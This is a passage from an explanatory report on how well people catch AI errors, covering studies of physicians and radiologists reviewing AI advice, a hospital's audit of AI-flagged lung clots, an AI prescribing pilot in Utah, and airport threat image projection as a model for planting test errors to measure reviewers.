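Primary care physicians were less swayed by wrong explanations in a larger study of skin diagnosis. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 physicians with several kinds of AI explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the final version published in August 2026, reports that a language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The physicians'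 accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that experts compare an explanation with what they already know, while for a less experienced user it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them."

An explanation can therefore still be worth showing to people who are easily misled, if the AI is accurate enough. If the two percentages are changes from the same baseline, explanations would raise lay people's overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 62% of the time, even though lay people would catch a smaller share of its errors.

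### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In other experiments, doctors received good advice but used it poorly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to judge from chest X-rays how likely each patient was to have various conditions. For some cases the radiologists also received the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

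The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, made them more accurate.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in a trial of chatbot-assisted diagnosis, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. The median score was 76% among physicians with access to a language model and 74% among those without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion",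 a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explained their radiologists' estimates. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

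A radiologist who treats an AI's evidence as separate from her own but gives it too little weight can rely on the AI too much in one case and too little in the next. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow that makes disease three times as likely as no disease, a probability of 75%. The AI also gives 75%. If the AI's answer is based on separate evidence, the combined odds are nine to one, or 90%. If its answer is based on the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the right answer is still 75%. A radiologist who treats the AI's evidence as separate but gives it half weight multiplies her odds by the square root of 3 instead of by 3, and arrives at about 84%. That is too low in the first case and too high in the second, even though she discounted the AI in both.

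In the next case she again sees a shadow that suggests a 75% chance of disease, but the AI has separate and stronger evidence that the patient is healthy, with odds of nine to one against disease. Combining the two correctly gives odds of three to one against, or a 25% chance of disease. She gives the AI's evidence only half weight and arrives at 50%, so this time she relies on the AI too little.

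In the researchers' model, a radiologist cannot do worse than she would alone just by giving the AI too little weight. The losses in accuracy come from counting the same evidence twice, once in her own reading and again in the AI's. If a harmless shadow misleads both of them, the AI's agreement makes her more confident in the mistake.

The experiments with planted errors are therefore compatible with this one. A high catch rate requires a reviewer to give the AI little weight when it is wrong and a lot when it is right. A reviewer who gives it moderate weight every time will follow some wrong advice and ignore some right advice, and a measure of average reliance will not reveal either problem. The experiments also gave radiologists different expectations of the AI. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, while Agarwal's received probabilities that showed how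 certain each AI prediction was.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to properly combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers should be less influenced by an AI's answer if they make their own judgement first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea and two others on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

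| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI's answer shown at once | AI's answer delayed or hidden at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Delaying or hiding the AI's answer raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%. People who never saw the AI still did much better on those questions. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs and found no significant differences between them, so the 27% applies to all three together, not to judgement-first review alone.

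Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people rejected more of the AI's right answers. The paper doesn't give figures for questions where the AI was right, but the other two rows imply that the false override rate rose from about 28% to 33%. At those rates, the change helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, people would catch about 10 more errors per 1,000 cases but lose about 48 more right answers. This estimate is rough, since small errors in the overall figures could bring the 5-point rise close to zero or double it. The trade-off should be better for professionals who know the work well, because they would have less reason to reject a right answer.

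Participants tended to prefer and trust the AI less in the designs where they handled its errors better. When the AI was wrong, the new designs significantly improved results on the full task of choosing both ingredients only among people who said they enjoy thinking hard.

The newer skin-diagnosis study suggests that order matters for professionals too. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more, particularly when it came with a language model's explanation. Greater deference lowers both the catch rate and the false override rate, so this finding alone does not show which order leads to fewer errors. In one version of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists assess every case without the AI before assessing it with the AI, and found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality. A radiologist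 who forms a view first still does not know whether the AI is responding to the same feature of the image.

Judgement-first review also makes disagreeing no more work than agreeing, because the reviewer has to enter her own answer in every case. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect. Immigration caseworkers using IPIC also have to do extra work when they reject a recommendation.

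The main drawback of having doctors work through each case alone before reading the model's answer is the extra time. In Goh and colleagues' trial, physicians spent an average of 519 seconds per case with the language model and 565 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors who worked alone first would lose that small saving and need some extra time to compare the two answers. Cigna would have needed far more extra time, since spending five minutes on each file would have turned about 100 hours of signing denials into 25,000.

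An organisation that can't do this for every case could do it for a random sample. Reviewers would record a decision, see the system's answer and decide again, and an independent expert would then judge the same cases. The results would show how often the system's answer leads reviewers to correct their own mistakes and how often it leads them to abandon a right answer.

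## Doctors checking AI in hospitals and clinics: high agreement with real corrections

Some hospitals already have independent experts review some of the decisions doctors make with AI. At Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, radiologists and an AI tool agreed on 97.79% of 32,501 lung scans, and specialists re-read the scans on which they disagreed. The specialists agreed with the radiologist nearly nine times out of ten, so agreement between doctors and AI can be very high even when the doctors correct real errors. But nobody re-read the scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed, so the share of the AI's errors that radiologists caught is unknown.

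### Northwell: a second reading for every disagreement

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. More than 30% of untreated patients die. To look for a clot, staff inject dye and take a CT scan, and a radiologist searches hundreds of images for dark gaps in the bright vessels. Northwell also runs these scans through software from the company Aidoc, which flags suspected clots so that radiologists can read those scans sooner. In an earlier study reported by Diagnostic Imaging, the software cut the wait for a positive result from 21.5 minutes to 11.3.

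In *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, Carey describes how Northwell finds and settles disagreements between radiologists and AI. Radiologists record in each report whether they saw a clot. A program compares that entry with the text of the report, and staff check any mismatch by hand. If the radiologist and the AI disagree, an expert radiologist re-reads the scan. The study treats the expert's reading as correct, and the hospital corrects the patient's report if necessary.

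The final results appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the experts agreed with the radiologist in 85.6% of cases where only the AI had reported a clot, and in 89.8% where only the radiologist had. Together with the study's totals, these percentages imply roughly the following counts.

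| Who reported a clot | Scans | Expert found a clot | Expert found none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and AI | 2,717 | not re-read | not re-read |
| Radiologist only | 538 | 483 | 55 |
| AI only | 181 | 26 | 155 |
| Neither | 29,065 | not re-read | not re-read |

Radiologists overrode the AI on 719 scans. They corrected an error on 638 of them (88.73%) and introduced one on the other 81, leaving 557 fewer errors than the AI's results alone. Errors that both made don't affect this difference, because they remain with or without the review. If the experts' verdicts are sound, the review clearly helped, and radiologists changed only about 0.25% of the AI's right answers.

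The share of AI errors that radiologists caught can't be measured this way, because experts re-read only the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Every AI error they found was one that the radiologist had corrected, so even a careless radiologist would appear to catch 100%. In a news release quoted by the trade publication RT, Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, one of the researchers, said that radiologists who saw the AI's results had "a sensitivity of 99.2%", meaning that they found 3,200 of 3,226 known clots. That total leaves out any clot that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

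If 1% of the 29,065 scans that the AI and the radiologist both called clear contained a clot, that would add 291 missed clots. Radiologists would then have caught 62% of the clots the AI missed, and their sensitivity would be 91%. If the share were 0.1%, they would have caught 94%, with a sensitivity of 98%. Some shared misses are likely, because a small clot can be hard for both to see and a clear result from the AI may reassure the radiologist. But agreement was highest for recent clots and those in the central arteries, which are the most dangerous, so shared misses may mostly involve less dangerous clots.

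Northwell could narrow this range by re-reading a random sample of the scans that both called clear. If 1% of those scans contained a clot, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 scans, roughly four times as many as the experts re-read for the disagreements.

Expert verdicts are also open to doubt. When Goldberg-Stein presented the same 32,501 scans at a 2024 conference, Carey reported 708 disagreements, with the AI right in 23% of them rather than the final 11.3%. By those figures, radiologists corrected 545 errors and introduced 163, so the review still helped, but about a third less than under the final figures.

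The 88.73% also doesn't mean that radiologists are better than AI at finding clots. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (2023), researchers ran an AI on the scans of 3,316 patients whose radiologists had already written their reports. Of 717 known clots, the AI missed 23 and the radiologists missed 60. The AI raised 2 false alarms and the radiologists raised 9, so the AI was right in 69 of the 94 disagreements (73%). At Northwell, a radiologist who had overlooked a clot could see the AI's flag and change her mind, so the remaining disagreements were cases where the radiologist had kept her view. Northwell's AI also missed at least 15% of the clots, compared with about 3% in the earlier study.

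### Why did radiologists stop rejecting the AI's flags?

A longer study at another hospital system, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), followed how radiologists' responses to AI changed over several years. It examined 117,063 scans for suspected lung clots, read by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites introduced an AI tool between August 2019 and July 2022, and the researchers had its results for 53,880 scans. When the tool detects a clot, it shows the radiologist an orange alert and a preview of the suspicious image.

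Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's clot flags in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI reported no clot, they diagnosed one in only 2–3% of cases throughout. Because the AI flagged only about 11% of scans, the fall from 30% to 12% would raise the overall agreement rate, which averaged 96.7%, by only about two percentage points.

Radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right. Or they may have gradually come to defer to the AI and checked less carefully, which would be automation bias. Both explanations fit the same fall in rejections when invented numbers are used for the unknown quantities.

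| Per 1,000 flags | If radiologists learned | If they deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are false alarms | 100 | 300 |
| Year one: false alarms rejected | 90 | 270 |
| Year one: real clots rejected | 210 | 30 |
| Year two: false alarms rejected | 90 | 110 |
| Year two: real clots rejected | 30 | 10 |
| Errors left, year one | 220 | 60 |
| Errors left, year two | 40 | 200 |

In both columns, radiologists reject 300 flags in the first year and 120 in the second, but the number of errors falls by four fifths in one column and more than triples in the other. Much of this difference comes from the share of flags that are false, shown in the table's first row. If only 5% of flags were false, at least 250 of the 300 rejections in year one would have been mistakes, and the fall in rejections would mostly be an improvement. Northwell's experts confirmed 155 false alarms among about 2,900 flags,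 or 5%, but this is a minimum because nobody re-read the flags that radiologists accepted.

Other changes could also have contributed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with flags for fear of missed diagnoses and lawsuits. The company improved the tool's interface during the study. Some sites also joined after the first year, so the cross-site averages for years one and two cover different groups of radiologists.

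Some patients had a second scan within 30 days, but the results do not settle whether the radiologist or the AI was right about the first. The paper's text gives the number of these patients as 1,375, while a chart caption gives 4,095. When the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on the second scan in 65% of cases and both found one in 31%. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not report, both found none on the second scan in 54% of cases. The percentages and test statistics imply that the first group had only 26 patients and the second 48.

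A second scan shows only whether there is a clot at that time. Treatment may have dissolved the first clot, or a new one may have formed since the first scan. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both reported a clot on the first scan, they both reported one on the second in only 36% of cases. Patients who return for another scan are also unusual, since most don't need one. The results are compatible with many rejections being right and some being wrong, but they aren't broken down by year, so they can't show which kind became rarer.

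Death rates are also inconclusive. The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged after the AI arrived, although the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%. The later period included the Covid pandemic and a larger share of scans from emergency departments, so the rise can't be attributed to the AI.

Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. If they received similar patients, they can't all have been right, but the difference in rates alone doesn't show who was wrong. Some of the difference is also due to chance. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read 300 in total, or about seven each, and at the usual rate fewer than one of those seven would be flagged. A radiologist who sees five flags in a year and rejects 12% on average has a 53% chance of rejecting none. The fall in the median radiologist's rejection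 rate, from about 20% to zero, is therefore weaker evidence of blind acceptance than it appears.

The tool also recorded how often radiologists moved their cursor over the image that had triggered a flag. The quarter who did this least (for 8% of flags) and the quarter who did it most (for 45%) both rejected 19% of flags. The researchers suggest that the first group relied on their own reading, while the second examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to doubt it. If so, two different ways of reviewing led to the same rejection rate, and it is unclear which catches more errors.

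Combining the two studies' methods would give a better answer. Experts could re-read a random sample of each year's flags, including those that radiologists had accepted. If radiologists had learned, false alarms would be no more common among the accepted flags in year two than in year one, and fewer of the rejected flags would be real clots. If they had only become more deferential, false alarms would be more common among the accepted flags. Northwell's procedure would not detect that increase, because it counts false alarms that radiologists accept as agreements.

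### Swedish breast screening: using AI to allocate attention

Northwell's radiologists read every scan whatever the AI's result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Sweden in which the AI helped decide how much human review each scan received. The trial enrolled 105,934 women, according to HealthDay (2026). For half of them, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. For the other half, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings on the images, according to Lund University.

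Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, epocrates reports. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received an all-clear. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites an interim analysis which found that AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The remaining cancers were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening round, or within two years of the last round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women. The percentages then imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer found afterwards. Because women were randomly assigned to the groups, some of the other 65 cancers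 would probably have come to light only after the follow-up period, or never have caused trouble. Part of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may therefore come from earlier detection of slow-growing cancers.

This is good evidence for the whole arrangement, but it doesn't measure how well radiologists catch the AI's errors, because the 80.5% combines the AI's scores, its marks on the images and the radiologists' own reading. If the AI rarely scored a cancer as low-risk, the single readers could have missed every such cancer and the result could still have been the same.

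The arrangement may even make some of the AI's mistakes harder to correct. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, one radiologist reads the scan instead of two. Cancers should also be rarer among low-scoring scans, so the prevalence effect makes them easier to miss. Cancers in high-scoring scans are easier to catch, because two radiologists read each scan and have more reason to expect a cancer. This gain can easily outweigh the loss on low-scoring scans, because most cancers should have high scores if the AI works well.

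Unlike Northwell's study, the trial has later diagnoses, which can reveal cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed, though some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening. Researchers could estimate the catch rate for low scores by taking all the women with a low score who turned out to have cancer, including those diagnosed later, and calculating what share the single reader had recalled for further tests.

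### Utah: what 100 correct prescriptions can prove

In October 2026, Utah authorised a pilot that uses human review to decide when an AI can work with less of it. The AI, from a company called Nolla Health, writes first prescriptions for acne and can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

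- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the company issues it.
- From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
- After the 500th patient, a physician checks a sample each week.

The contract, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months from launch. It requires the company to follow its own safety protocol, bars it from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's output, and says that Utah does not endorse the technology.

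Suppose the physician finds no errors in the first 100 patients' prescriptions. If the AI's true error rate is *e* and errors occur independently, the chance of no errors in 100 prescriptions is (1 − *e*)^100. This chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3%, so finding no errors rules out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. The true rate could be far lower, but 100 cases are too few to show that.

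This calculation assumes that the physician notices every error. If she catches only a share *c*, the chance that she finds none is (1 − *ce*)^100, and the upper bound becomes about 3% divided by *c*.

| Physician's catch rate | Upper bound after no errors found in 100 patients | After none found in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 14.8% | 3.0% |

The last row is plausible, since inexperienced radiologists corrected only about 20% of the wrong categories they saw on mammograms. A physician who approves everything unread will also report no errors, so her record is not evidence of the AI's accuracy. Careless review therefore makes the AI look ready for the next stage sooner than careful review does.

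The difference matters because in the second stage, patients receive their prescriptions before anyone checks them. About 12 of those 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription at an error rate of 3%, and about 24 at 5.9%. For acne creams, most such mistakes are probably mild, and starting with a short list of such treatments makes sense. The same 100 cases would be far too few for a drug that could kill a patient who shouldn't take it.

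Even a perfect reviewer can't catch an error that doesn't occur in the cases reviewed. If the AI mishandles a kind of patient who makes up one in 200 of its users, there is a 61% chance that the first 100 patients will include none of them. Utah's earlier pilot, in which another company's AI renews existing prescriptions, partly addresses this by counting each class of drug separately, so that errors with one class aren't masked by a good record with another. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class, and about 10% of later prescriptions then go to a random safety review. If the physician finds no errors in 250 renewals, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%, or 2.4% if the physician catches only half the errors.

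Weekly sampling serves a different purpose from approving each prescription. Suppose the acne AI writes 500 prescriptions a week, 1% of them wrong, and a physician checks 20 and catches half the errors among them. She would find an error about once every ten weeks, and by then the company would typically have issued around 50 wrong prescriptions. She would catch only 2% of all errors, so the sample would protect few patients directly. But it could show that the AI had become much worse, for example after an update. If the error rate rose to 20%, she would find at least one error in 88% of weeks.

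These figures all depend on the physician's catch rate, which Utah could measure during the first stage by planting errors or having a second physician review cases independently. The agreement already allows the company to share data with outside auditors for "statistical validation", so Utah could ask the auditors to arrange this measurement before the AI starts prescribing without prior approval.

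## Airport bag screening: planting false threats to measure the reviewer

Many airports test their security screeners with threat image projection, software that adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to scans of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. It is the longest-running example of planting errors in reviewers' work to measure how well they catch them. Screeners look for weapons rather than an algorithm's mistakes, but like people reviewing an accurate AI, they have to find a rare problem among thousands of cases with nothing wrong.

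### How threat image projection works

The software adds an image of a prohibited item to between 1% and 4% of bags, at a random position. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the software had planted it. If so, the screener inspects the same bag again without the planted image. If not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who lets a planted item through also finds out at once. The screener's score is the catch rate, the share of planted items they notice.

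At many European airports, screeners who score below a minimum must take more training and pass an image test before they resume work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025).

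### Experiments on rare targets

One reason for planting threats is the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. When targets become rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image, decide sooner that nothing is there, and become less willing to report a target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They therefore also raise fewer false alarms.

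Wolfe's team later tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped people find more of the rare targets. For that remedy, the team added short bursts of images in which targets were common and told people after each one whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

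Rarity seems to affect detection separately for each kind of target. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a mobile game in which players screened bags for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

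### How many planted images does it take to rate a screener?

Buser and colleagues studied cabin baggage screening at one European airport from July 2015 to June 2019. Software added a false threat image to 2.9% of bags. The data contain 1,199,838 of these images and the responses of 728 screeners.

Some planted images are much harder than others, so a score based on a few of them depends heavily on luck. Psychologists measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them:

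reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of measured scores

A reliability of 0 means that the differences in scores are pure chance, and a reliability of 1 means that chance plays no part. True scores are unknown, so the researchers divided each screener's images at random into two halves and calculated how strongly the two scores correlated across screeners. This correlation is the reliability of a test half as long. The Spearman-Brown formula then predicts the reliability of a longer test. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability:

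*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the first half-year, a score based on 93 images had a reliability of 0.7. To find how many images are needed for 0.9, set the formula equal to 0.9 and solve for *k*:

*k* = (0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 3.9

The test has to be about 3.9 times as long, or 359 images. The paper gives 357, and the difference comes from rounding. The formula assumes that the extra images are similar to the first ones. Buser and colleagues found that its predictions closely matched the reliabilities they observed for tests of different lengths.

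According to the paper, a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. When a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, its reliability should be at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Many screeners saw too few images to reach those levels. They averaged 345 images per half-year, which required inspecting about 12,000 bags. In the first half-year, about a quarter of them saw fewer than the 159 images needed for 0.8, and about half saw fewer than the 357 needed for 0.9. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 required 728 images, and no screener had seen that many.

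A test with low reliability can be unfair to screeners. Suppose an airport retrains anyone who scores below 80%, and a screener's true catch rate is 85%. If the images are equally hard, the screener would score below 80% by bad luck about 9% of the time on a test of 93 images, and 0.4% of the time on a test of 357.

The number of images needed rose because screeners' scores rose. As the average approached and then passed 90%, screeners had less room to differ, so chance accounted for a larger share of the differences between them, even though their scores were no less precise. Suppose each of an airport's screeners sees 100 planted images and the average catch rate is 80%. Chance alone then gives the scores a standard deviation of 4 points. If screeners' true catch rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, the reliability is 36 ÷ (36 + 16), or 0.69. If it is only 3 points, the reliability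 is 9 ÷ (9 + 16), or 0.36. The airport knows its overall catch rate equally well in both cases, but in the second it can't reliably tell which screeners are weak. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score nears 90%.

### Do the scores predict whether screeners find real weapons?

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people it had recruited tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 of these tests with the same screeners' scores on planted images. They adjusted for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test.

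Screeners found the item in 79% of covert tests. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of finding it (46% in the paper's results table, 48% in its text). That corresponds to finding about 85% of items instead of 79%. Test difficulty mattered more, since the odds of finding the item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest.

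This is good evidence that the scores measure a real skill. Earlier evidence was weaker, as a 2017 study by Stephen Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one set of data and none in another. Covert tests are more realistic than planted images, but they are too rare to rate individual screeners. The average screener in the analysis had 2.5 covert tests and 1,072 planted images. An airport can therefore compare screeners by their scores on planted images and use covert tests to check that those scores measure real skill.

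Screeners scored higher on planted images than in covert tests, so a screener who notices 90% of planted weapons will probably notice fewer than 90% of real ones. The scores are better for comparing screeners or tracking them over time than for estimating how many real threats get through. This limitation is more serious for AI review, because an organisation needs to know the actual catch rate to tell whether review removes more errors than it adds.

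### Why planted threats are easier to find

Some planted images look unrealistic. In the 2022 study of realism, 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from a European airport. They judged that 24% contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images. The share was 65% when the software had placed the item among loose objects in a tray and 8% when it had placed the item in a bag.

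These flaws had little effect on scores. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same 600 images to 83 other screeners, mixed with images without threats. Screeners found items at an odd angle to everything around them more often, by about 6.5 percentage points. Only one image in six had this flaw, so removing it would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. Items that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener has to notice the item before seeing that its position is impossible.

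Easy bags distorted the scores much more. When the researchers left out images of uncluttered bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 points. A smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag, but the software often plants the threat in an uncluttered one. A planted error can therefore look real and still be a poor test if the case is easier than those where real errors tend to occur.

Screeners may also score higher because they have seen the planted images before. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study had two collections of about 1,000 images each, with every item shown from four angles. It replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Over four years, an average screener would have seen about 2,760 planted images, including many of the same items several times. Scores rose during those years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had memorised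 the images. An airport could find out by comparing scores on new and old images.

### Does planting threats make people more alert?

Planting threats makes them less rare, so it might improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, with students who searched for a T among Ls. In the ordinary version, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In another version, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and showed the students the answer after each of these. With the added displays, students found more of the Ts in the original 250, without raising more false alarms.

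In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. They became no better at finding one letter when every added display contained the other, but they found more of both when each letter appeared in at least a fifth of the added displays. A possible explanation comes from an eye-tracking experiment, in which students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter the researchers had added more often. They didn't inspect more of each display. A final experiment suggested that the benefit came from targets seeming more common and not from feedback alone.

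If reviewers of AI decisions respond the same way, planting wrong drug doses would help them find wrong doses but not missing allergy warnings. The size of any benefit in practice is uncertain because Becker and colleagues raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, whereas airports raise it from almost nothing to a few per cent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read every image. But a second reader costs far more than a few planted cases, so planting could still be worthwhile where a second reader is unaffordable.

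Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who reports something suspicious and learns that the software did not plant it may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. They recommend adding frequent covert tests so that screeners also expect real threats.

If planted errors make reviewers more alert, the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. An organisation that plants errors every January and then stops could overestimate its catch rate for the rest of the year. It can avoid this by planting errors all year, or by planting so few that reviewers' expectations barely change. Evans and colleagues took the second approach when they added 50 cancer cases to nine months of ordinary mammogram readings.

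### Choosing and hiding errors in AI review

An insurer or hospital could test the people who review its AI's decisions in a similar way. The most realistic errors to plant are the AI's own, which the organisation can collect from appeals, later outcomes and second reviews. But somebody has already caught those errors, so they are probably easier to catch than the ones nobody has noticed. The set should also include omissions, the only errors that all of Litvak's AI reviewing systems missed. It should cover a range of severity too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors ranging from subtle to blatant in papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and found that almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant ones. An organisation could therefore get a high or a low catch rate from the same reviewers by changing the mix of subtle and blatant errors.

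Each planted error also needs a clear right answer, which tends to make the test easier than real work. The *EduPanel* study changed 34 of its AI's scores for teaching videos by at least two points on a five-point scale, then dropped eight of the changes because experts had no clear consensus on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Errors a real AI makes on questions with debatable answers are probably harder to notice.

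The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors. The altered scores looked like all the others, and no more than three of the ten scores for any video were altered. Hiding an error in written work takes more care. If someone changes a dose from 10 mg to 100 mg but leaves an explanation that mentions 10 mg, a reviewer can spot the contradiction without knowing anything about the drug. A colleague can check for such clues by trying to pick out the planted cases from a mixed pile. If the colleague does better than chance without knowing the right answers, the planted cases contain a giveaway.

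Reviewers can know that some errors are planted, as long as they don't know which ones. Airport screeners know that the software monitors them. Ghanem recommends keeping the test cases confidential and replacing them regularly, because anyone who learns them can prepare for them. If pay or discipline depends on the score, reviewers have more reason to look for signs of a test instead of signs of an error.

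### Preventing harm from planted errors

A planted weapon exists only on the screener's monitor, so missing it endangers nobody, but a planted error in a patient's file or a benefit claim could do damage if a reviewer approved it. The safest method is to plant a copy of an old, correctly decided case with the names and dates changed. The software should also intercept the reviewer's answer, so that approving a wrong denial never sends a letter and approving a harmful command never runs it. An organisation that alters a live case should restore the right answer as soon as the reviewer responds, and should never alter an urgent case.

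### Measuring false overrides

A test that contains only errors, such as threat image projection, can't show how often reviewers reject good decisions. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the system counted how many bags screeners rejected when no image had been planted. But screeners rejected many of those bags for problems such as oversized liquids, so the count didn't measure false alarms.

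Reviewers can cancel out the benefit of catching an AI's errors by overriding even a small share of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, they introduce as many errors as they fix when they override about 1.6% of its correct decisions (the false override rate). Telling a false override rate of 1% from one of 1.6% takes about 1,000 cases in which the AI is known to be right, ten times a reasonable number of planted errors.

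An organization can save expert time by having an expert check only the decisions that reviewers override, much as Northwell did with its lung scans. If a reviewer overrides 200 decisions out of 10,000, the expert reads only those 200 cases, and the expert's verdicts show how many right decisions the reviewer changed. Planted errors then measure how often the reviewer lets errors through.

### How many errors to plant

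For a catch rate *c* measured on *n* planted errors, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *n*). Halving the margin takes four times as many planted errors.

| Planted errors | Margin of error at an 80% catch rate | Cases to review if 2% contain a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 1,250 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 5,000 |
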